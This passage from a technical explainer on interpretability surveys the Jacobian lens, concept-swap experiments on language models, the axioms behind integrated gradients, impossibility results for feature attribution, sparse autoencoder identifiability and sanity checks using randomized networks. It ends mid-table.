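The second formula gives a ranked list of tokens for an activation. Each row of the product *W*_U*J*_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token, so nobody has to label the directions. The row for "spider" is the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most increases the model's tendency to output "spider" now or later.

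*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it.

### Why averaging gives a general feature

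A gradient for a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with how the model uses that concept in the prompt. The following example compares the effects of two directions on the score for "spider" in three contexts.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Direction B | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

In context 1, direction B has three times the effect of direction A. But B's effect depends on the surrounding text and cancels out when averaged across contexts, while A pushes the model towards "spider" in every context. Averaging therefore keeps A, which is closer to a representation of spiders.

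The tuned lens, an older alternative, also translates between layers, but researchers train its translation to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to give the answer early and miss the intermediate steps. Nanda explains the difference in a review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model is processing the concept of basketball, later layers add many related ideas, and a translation trained on outputs learns to predict those too. A derivative describes a change too small to trigger this further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains.

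The lens is also simple to compute. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), each prompt takes one forward pass, plus a backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream, which usually has thousands. Researchers do this once per model, and reading an activation afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication. An SAE, by contrast, needs a separate training run for each layer, followed by labelling.

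### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions by intervening, because a readable list of words doesn't show that the model uses them. They measured how much of an activation lies along the directions for two words, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, an activation with 4 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 4 units of "ant". Because the two directions usually aren't perpendicular, the procedure first solves for the pair of amounts that together best match the activation.

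Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions that need a similar unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 54 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

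The swap might work only because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", so that swapping in "ant" pushes the model directly towards "6". Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to work out the number of legs.

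Another experiment applied the same swap to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly before the swap, especially numbers. The model may process small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the tokens.

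To test whether these directions matter more than others, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while keeping the lens part at its original value, the answer changed in only 6 percent of trials, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the new concept back into the lens directions.

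Some tasks don't depend on these directions. On a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed its choice of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" for both kinds of task, so a word's presence in the list isn't evidence that the task depends on it.

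### How much of the method is new

One objection to the Jacobian lens is that it is old gradient attribution under a new name, and its formula is largely the same. Apart from the final normalisation, the lens scores a token by multiplying the activation by the averaged gradient of that token's output score. This is gradient times input at a hidden layer, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used in 2018. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also used Jacobians, six months before the Jacobian lens, to score how much each token in a prompt influences a prediction.

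*Jacobian Scopes* uses the gradient for one prompt, so its scores apply only to that prompt. The Jacobian lens instead gives a fixed set of directions that researchers can look for, add or remove in any prompt. TCAV also gives fixed directions, but it needs a labelled set of examples for each one.

| Method | Source of the direction or part | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | A probe trained on labelled examples | Of a class score, for each image |
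| Attribution patching | Any internal part of the model | Of a chosen measure, for each prompt |
| Sparse feature circuits | SAEs | Of a chosen measure and of later features, for each prompt |
| Attribution graphs | Cross-layer transcoders | Of later features and output scores, with attention and normalisation frozen |
| Jacobian lens | The averaged gradient itself | Of the final residual stream, averaged over prompts and positions |

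It is less clear how much each part of the lens method contributes. Averaging over many prompts seems to matter little. According to Nanda, a lens computed from 10 prompts works almost as well as one from 1,000, and even a single prompt gives respectable results. Averaging may still be necessary, since one 128-token prompt already contains more than 8,000 pairs of positions to average over. Including later positions matters more. Versions of the lens that use only one output position do only slightly better than the logit lens in quantitative tests, though they seem better in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens, which uses no gradient, already captures much of the same structure.

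The swap experiments are better evidence for the method than its formula is. They show that the directions have effects on prompts that weren't used in the averaging, which an attribution for one prompt can't show.

### Where the lens works

The lens has a direction for a concept only if the concept is a single token in the model's vocabulary. In the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and two students found single tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean?" and appear in the lens when a sentence is ambiguous. They suspect that English-language models represent the same thing, but a lens with an English vocabulary has no single word for it.

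Barez and colleagues note that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings are most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the network. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the lens just shows the next token.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the failure in early layers. They compare the averaged Jacobian with the best linear prediction of the model's later states from an activation. The two would be identical if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Error arises because activations aren't Gaussian and because the rest of the network isn't linear. Both sources of error shrink towards the output in Qwen3-8B, because fewer layers remain to make the relationship nonlinear.

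Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject this account because real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and show that in four open models it doesn't. Instead of treating the average as an approximation, they work out which directions survive it. The effect of a direction in the averaged Jacobian is the product of three numbers:

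- the average size of its effect on later states,
- how consistent the effect is from one later token to the next,
- how consistent it is from one context to another.

Direction B in the table of three contexts has an average size of 2, but its consistency across contexts is 0, so the product is 0. A document's overall topic, for example, would score high on all three, but the part of speech of the current word changes too quickly to do so. In the four open models, the lens's directions were more consistent than random ones on text not used to compute them. The theory also explains why the lens can find influential directions that hold little of the variance, since the product doesn't include variance.

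Both analyses suggest that a plain average of the Jacobians isn't the best choice. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten words. Keeping only the top 20 percent of pairs raised this count from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks. The count fell to 16.5 when they kept only the top 1 percent, and filtering didn't help at all for questions with an intermediate step.

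Results also vary between models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda reproduced the results on multilingual prompts but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of experimental mistakes or a weaker model. For questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the less interesting explanation is still possible for that model. The LessWrong post *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed replication on a much older and smaller model. The post's code passed two checks, including one showing that it reproduces the logit lens exactly when *J* leaves activations unchanged, so a simple programming error is unlikely.

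Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them. Petrowitsch and colleagues encountered the second kind of error when they used the lens to look for hidden behaviours in altered models. The lens ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers, which often cancelled its advantage when they combined the layers.

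The J++-lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement of the original lens, gave better results. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and combines the eight averages with weights that favour readable results. It also replaces the ordinary backward pass with relevance propagation, which reduces the noise that builds up through normalisation and MLPs. The weights come from labelled tasks with known intermediate steps, so unlike the original lens, the J++-lens can't be computed from ordinary text alone.

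## What has been proved about each family

A proof about an attribution method covers every network that meets its assumptions, not only the networks researchers have tested. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to proofs because they couldn't design an experiment that tested the attribution method alone. If deleting the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the class score, the attributions may be right, or the network may never have seen images with missing pixels. So they listed properties that an attribution method should have, called axioms, and used them to design integrated gradients.

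| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the reference input differ in one input feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. |
| Dummy | An input feature that never affects the output gets an attribution of 0. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. |
| Linearity | If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
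| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the reference input. |
| Symmetry | Two input features that the function treats interchangeably get equal attributions if their values are equal and their reference values are equal. |

The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation fail implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues show with two networks:

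- *f* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))
- *g* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

The networks *f* and *g* compute the same function, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for *f* but 2 and −1 for *g*. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT therefore violates implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. AttnLRP also violates it when its attributions change with the order of multiplication.

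### Which axioms single out integrated gradients

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along the straight line from the reference input to the real one. Adding them up along another path gives a different method, and all methods of this kind are called path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that an average over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms.

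Both claims are false as stated. The claim about path methods came from a theorem in economics about sharing the cost of a project among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that in the economic setting more demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition holds for neural networks, whose outputs can fall as an input rises.

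Without those restrictions, a path can double back. For the function *x*₁ × *x*₂, with the reference input (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), a path could go around the square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The attributions are then −1 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but *x*₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output in the square.

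Lundstrom and colleagues use another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, to exclude paths on which an input reverses direction. If moving the inputs from their reference values towards their real values never lowers the output, no attribution may be negative. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths on which no input reverses direction.

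The claim about symmetry fails because the axiom applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal reference values. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in others. For *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (2, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference, such a method could change *x*₁ before *x*₂, which would give attributions of 0 and 6. Integrated gradients gives 3 and 3.

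Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A change of units can turn the input (2, 3) into (1, 1) while the reference stays at (0, 0). Symmetry then applies and requires a straight path, which remains straight after conversion back to the original units.

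When the pixel encoding changes, the reference input for integrated gradients has to be re-encoded to match. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, although one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are the same, but integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gives them different maps, because zero is black in one encoding and white in the other. The difference disappears when the reference is a black image for both networks.

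Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that several other sets of axioms also single out integrated gradients, including one based on how a method treats products. For *x*₁¹⁰⁰ × *x*₂ at (2, 2), with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to *x*₁. The method that switches inputs in every possible order attributes half to each. The first split looks fairer if credit should depend on how many times an input enters the product, but a user need not accept that principle. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, because economists have proved that no way of sharing costs has every desirable property.

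### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

The axioms don't determine which output to explain. For a classifier, it could be a raw class score or a probability, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradients of the raw scores can be almost anything. The softmax computes

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*)

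where *sᵢ* is the score of class *i*. Now add the same function of the input, *g*(*x*), to every score. Since exp(*sᵢ* + *g*) = exp(*sᵢ*) × exp(*g*), the factor exp(*g*) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. All the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇*sᵢ* to ∇*sᵢ* + ∇*g*, and *g* can be any function.

Suppose the score for "dog" is 2*x*₁ and the score for "cat" is *x*₂. The gradient of the "dog" score is (2, 0), so only *x*₁ seems to matter. Adding −2*x*₁ + 5*x*₂ to both scores makes the "dog" score 5*x*₂. Its gradient is now (0, 5), so only *x*₂ seems to matter, although the network makes exactly the same predictions.

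This affects any gradient method that explains a single raw score, as saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM usually do. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) argues that it also affects DeepLIFT and relevance propagation, and demonstrates the problem on the image classifier VGG19. After the alteration, heatmaps based on raw scores highlight the upper left corner whatever the image's class, while heatmaps based on probabilities don't change.

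One remedy is therefore to explain probabilities. The gradient of the log probability is

∇log *pᵢ* = ∇*sᵢ* − Σ*ⱼ* *pⱼ*∇*sⱼ*

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the formula adds ∇*g* once and subtracts it once, so it cancels. *g* also cancels in the difference between two scores. In the example, "dog" minus "cat" is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ both before and after the change. Arras and colleagues therefore avoid the problem when they explain the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

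When the network is almost certain, using probabilities makes the two terms in the formula nearly cancel, and noise can dominate what remains. A score difference doesn't level off as probabilities do.

A tiny change in the function can also change its gradient a lot. Srinivas and Fleuret add a fast, shallow wave, ε sin(*mx*), to the training loss, which is minus the log probability of the class. With ε = 0.001 and *m* = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. This wave has much less effect on integrated gradients. By completeness, if it depends on only one input, it changes that input's attribution by at most 0.002.

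The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain *g*, even though nobody adds an arbitrary *g* during ordinary training. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce the same probabilities with very different score gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that saliency maps of ordinary networks nonetheless look sensible because the networks' class scores also act as an implicit model of what images in each class look like. When they trained image classifiers to strengthen this property, the gradients became better at identifying pixels that the classifier could do without, though accuracy fell from 78 to 72 percent. Training classifiers to weaken it made the gradients worse at this. If this explanation is right, a clear map for "dog" may show what dogs typically look like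 rather than why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

### When attributions do no better than guessing

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no complete and linear method can answer such questions reliably without further assumptions. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on switching inputs in different orders.

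The theorem has two main assumptions. The reference input must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The network must also belong to a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour farther away. Families of reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

A single input with value 1 and reference value 0 is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising the input slightly would raise the output.

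1. Network A outputs *x* everywhere, so raising *x* raises the output. By completeness, the attribution is 1 − 0 = 1.
2. Network B's output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1.1 at *x* = 0.9, then falls to 1 at *x* = 1 and 0.9 at *x* = 1.1. Raising *x* from 1 lowers the output, but the attribution is again 1 − 0 = 1.
3. The user sees the same attribution for both networks and can't tell which one they have.

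The same construction works for any two behaviours near the input and any attribution. We only need to adjust the function between the reference and the input so that its output at the reference has the required value. Linearity extends the argument to functions with many inputs. If a function depends on only one of its inputs, linearity requires that input to have the same attribution as it would if it were the only input, and completeness then determines the attribution's value.

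Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate a rule for interpreting attributions by two worst-case success rates, one on networks whose output rises and one on networks whose output falls. Flipping a coin gives 50 percent for each, and always answering "rises" gives 100 and 0. They prove that the two rates can never add up to more than 100 percent, which is the total for both of these ways of guessing.

Such worst cases could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. With a suitable set of reference inputs, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of functions of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a bell curve. On networks they trained on eight standard datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did better on images. However,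 the image test measured attributions for individual pixels, and people usually look for larger shapes in a heatmap.

The theorem doesn't apply in some cases. If the user knows that the model is linear, the attributions describe its behaviour correctly. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Although it fails the sensitivity axiom, it correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input, a task at which integrated gradients can fail. For larger changes, the user can make the change and run the network again.

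Complete attributions can still be correct despite the theorem. In the example, an attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the rise in the output from 0 to 1, but it doesn't show what happens beyond 1, which is what the user asked.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which concerns rankings of input features that carry almost the same information. Suppose income and house value rise and fall together, and two equally accurate networks each rely on a different one. A ranking is faithful if it puts first the feature that each network relies on, and stable if it is the same for both networks. No ranking can be both unless it ties the two features.

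### When sparse directions are unique

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem, because different features may explain the same activations equally well. Two SAEs may learn different directions, or they may learn the same directions but break an activation down into different features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) analyse both possibilities in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*.

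Four directions in a plane are enough to make the breakdown ambiguous:

- *d*₁ = (1, 0)
- *d*₂ = (0, 1)
- *d*₃ = (0.89, 0.45)
- *d*₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The activation (3, 3) equals 3*d*₁ + 3*d*₂ and also 2.24*d*₃ + 2.24*d*₄. Both sums use two features and leave no error, so neither is better for a TopK SAE that allows two active features. Nelson and colleagues prove that when an SAE uses directions like these, there is always another encoder that is just as accurate but activates different features on some inputs.

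The breakdown is unique if the directions are close enough to perpendicular. The exact condition, the restricted isometry property, is

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

Here *z* is a list of feature strengths, *D* is the matrix whose columns are the directions, and δ is a number below 1. If two lists, *z* and *z*′, produce the same activation, then *D*(*z* − *z*′) = 0. If the condition also holds for *z* − *z*′, the left-hand inequality implies that *z* − *z*′ has length 0, so the two lists are identical. In the example, (3, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2.24, 2.24) produce the same activation, so the four directions can't meet the condition.

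Checking every combination of directions is impossible. An SAE with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time has more than 10⁹⁶ of them. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for features that are active on the same input or on some pair of inputs in the data. They also make three main assumptions about the data and the SAEs:

- The reconstruction error is small for every input.
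- For each feature, some pair of inputs has that feature and no other in common, and no two features always occur together.
- The strengths of the active features vary enough, and not always in step with each other.

If two features always occurred together, for instance, another pair of directions in the same plane could replace theirs. Under these assumptions, two SAEs trained on the same data learn nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from their order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

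The original proof had a gap because its assumption about varying strengths was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the gap after a conference had accepted the paper, when they translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Strengthening the assumption repaired the proof.

The guarantee does not yet cover SAEs in practical use, because their errors are far too large. With 40 active features, the proof allows an error of less than 1 percent of an activation's length, even in the most favourable case. Nelson and colleagues' most accurate SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model, had a typical error of about 38 percent.

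One SAE design allows negative strengths, penalises directions that violate the condition, and refines its estimate of the strengths over five steps. On artificial data made from 4,096 known directions, separate training runs of this design activated almost the same features, with an overlap of 0.997 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.113 for ordinary TopK SAEs. On Pythia, it had the lowest error of the four designs tested but also the lowest overlap between runs, so reducing the error is not enough to make SAEs consistent across runs.

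Even perfect agreement between training runs wouldn't show that the features are the ones the model uses. Absorption lowers the training loss, so every run could absorb "starts with s" into the feature for "short" in the same way. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement as a minimum requirement and don't claim to recover the true features.

### Feature visualizations of arbitrary networks

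Adding the same function to every class score can also change a feature visualization without changing any prediction, because an image that maximises a raw class score depends on that score's gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that such images may be of limited use for explaining how a network classifies.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, extended the criticism to hidden neurons. They built networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how the neurons respond to photographs. Visualization starts from noise and produces images unlike any photograph, so one construction adds a circuit that distinguishes these artificial images from photographs. The circuit lets the neuron respond normally to photographs, but for artificial images it substitutes the response to a different pattern chosen by the designer, so the visualization shows that pattern.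 Another construction uses units that are inactive on ordinary photographs but become active during visualization.

A neuron with a single input shows why this is possible. Suppose inputs can range from 0 to 10, but photographs only ever give values from 0 to 5, and the neuron computes

ReLU(5 − *x*) + 100 × ReLU(*x* − 9)

On photographs the second term is always 0, so the neuron responds most strongly at *x* = 0. But its maximum over all inputs is at *x* = 10, and gradient ascent starting from 9.5 will find it. Replacing ReLU(5 − *x*) with ReLU(*x*) reverses the neuron's behaviour on photographs, yet the visualization is still *x* = 10.

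Geirhos and colleagues prove that feature visualization can reliably explain only a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. Looking at the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly would expose both constructions, because those photographs would lack the pattern in the visualization. Olah and colleagues used photographs this way to check whether a neuron detected dogs' heads or fur.

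### Applying the proofs to one trained network

These proofs use specially designed networks to show that a method's formula can't guarantee a correct explanation for every network. A network from ordinary training may not resemble them, and researchers can often check a particular network directly. If the map for a raw class score highlights different pixels from the map for the difference between two scores, the part that all the scores share is affecting the explanation. Researchers can also raise an applicant's income in the data and run the network again to see whether that change would have helped. The result holds for that network regardless of the impossibility theorem.

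The axioms have the opposite limitation. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for every network it applies to, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. So when the attributions add up correctly, that is no evidence that they reveal anything about the network being studied. Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy the axioms without producing a meaningful explanation.

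## Control tests with random networks and repeated training

A network with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. If a method gives much the same explanation for a random network as for a trained one, the explanation can't depend on what the trained network learned. Repeated training is another control. Researchers rerun the training from a different random starting point, while the thing they want to explain stays the same. If the explanation changes, part of it comes from the starting point.

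### Randomising an image classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector run on the same photographs. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, so they tested whether saliency maps change when a network loses what it has learned.

One test replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below as well, and so on down to the first layer. Each step produced a new map to compare with the original. For the photograph classifier Inception v3, this took 17 steps. Another test randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

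Another test used a new network trained on images with shuffled labels until it predicted the shuffled label for over 95 percent of them. The network could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass backward through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Guided Grad-CAM also failed. It takes its sharp detail from guided backpropagation, so that detail is poor evidence of what the network uses.

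For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including the rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with and without the signs of the attributions. A row of four pixels shows why this matters:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
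|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 10 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, random network | −1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Gradient times input, random | −5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without signs, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so the correlation is 1. With signs, the first pixel goes from the highest attribution to the lowest, and the correlation is −1. Over many random gradients, the signed correlation would average about 0. In the real tests, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps for several more steps. The outline came from the photograph, so a viewer could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

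Even the plain gradient of a very simple, untrained network can show edges in the input. Suppose a network slides the filter (2, −1) along a row of pixels, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For the row 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the filter gives a positive sum everywhere except at the third pixel, where 2 × 1 − 5 = −3 and ReLU outputs 0. The derivatives of the total with respect to the second to fifth pixels are 1, −1, 2 and 1. Among these, only the two pixels on either side of the jump from 1 to 5 have derivatives other than 1.

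### Does the task or the measure decide the result?

In the standard tests, each image usually contains one object in the middle. A random network may respond mainly to that object, and a trained network should respond to it too, so their saliency maps could match even if the attribution method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and design tasks in which the correct map for the trained network should differ from the random network's.

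One task used images of handwritten digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network was trained to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. A second task paired two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from a fixed group of classes that included "espresso". Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps differed clearly from those of random networks. The plain gradient did equally well.

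Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the network in some tasks, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye on a few examples. With ordinary photographs, someone debugging a classifier of single objects would still see almost the same map whether the classifier worked or not.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the measure of similarity. They consider SSIM, a standard measure that compares two images patch by patch and depends on how the pixel values in each pair of patches vary together. If a method ignores the network and outputs fresh random noise each time, the patches don't vary together, so the similarity is close to zero and the method gets a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

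Randomising a network from the top also leaves much of it unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can, so a faithful map should give the grass a low attribution both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. If one activation is ten times as large as another and both get random weights from the same bell curve, the smaller one makes the larger contribution only about 6 percent of the time. In the image classifier ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones.

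The randomisation test's results also conflicted with those of a test based on changing the image. Binder and colleagues replaced the regions with the highest attributions with blurred copies and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation did better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The researchers concede that blurred images are also unnatural inputs, and several of them helped invent relevance propagation. However, their argument about noise doesn't depend on this comparison.

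They conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use it to support new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low rank correlation between its maps before and after randomisation as evidence that they highlight what the model sees. A low correlation is good evidence that the maps depend on the weights, but a very noisy map could score just as well.

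### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
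- the model as it was before any training
- two versions with new random weights of the same average size as the trained ones, one of which kept the trained token embeddings
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random embedding

The researchers then took 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature and used that label to judge whether marked tokens in new texts activated the feature. In the largest of these models, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest model.

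In all versions except the control, a token always starts with the same embedding. The control shows that random layers don't erase this information. If an embedding is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the directions but not their strengths in the sum, so an SAE can still find those strengths.

Many features of the random networks therefore detected single tokens. One was active on "Christian" both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in a sentence about Christian leaders. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". A label that names the token predicts such a feature very well, so it correctly gets a high score, but the score doesn't measure whether the feature depends on anything the model learned.

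Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed lower in random ones. Some features of the trained models were active on many tokens and still had accurate labels.

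A feature with no meaning can also be active on many tokens, so entropy doesn't directly measure abstraction. The control had high entropy and low label scores, so the two measures are more useful together. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score doesn't show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

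Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise parts of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- A frozen decoder has fixed random directions for rebuilding the activation, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- A frozen encoder has fixed random directions for detecting features, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
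- A soft-frozen decoder can learn its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The main experiments used the middle of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. The table gives the scores for Batch TopK SAEs, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. For probing, the researchers picked the single feature that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately a probe could detect the concept from that feature alone, where guessing would score 0.5. For editing, they transferred feature strengths from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people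 there speak French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
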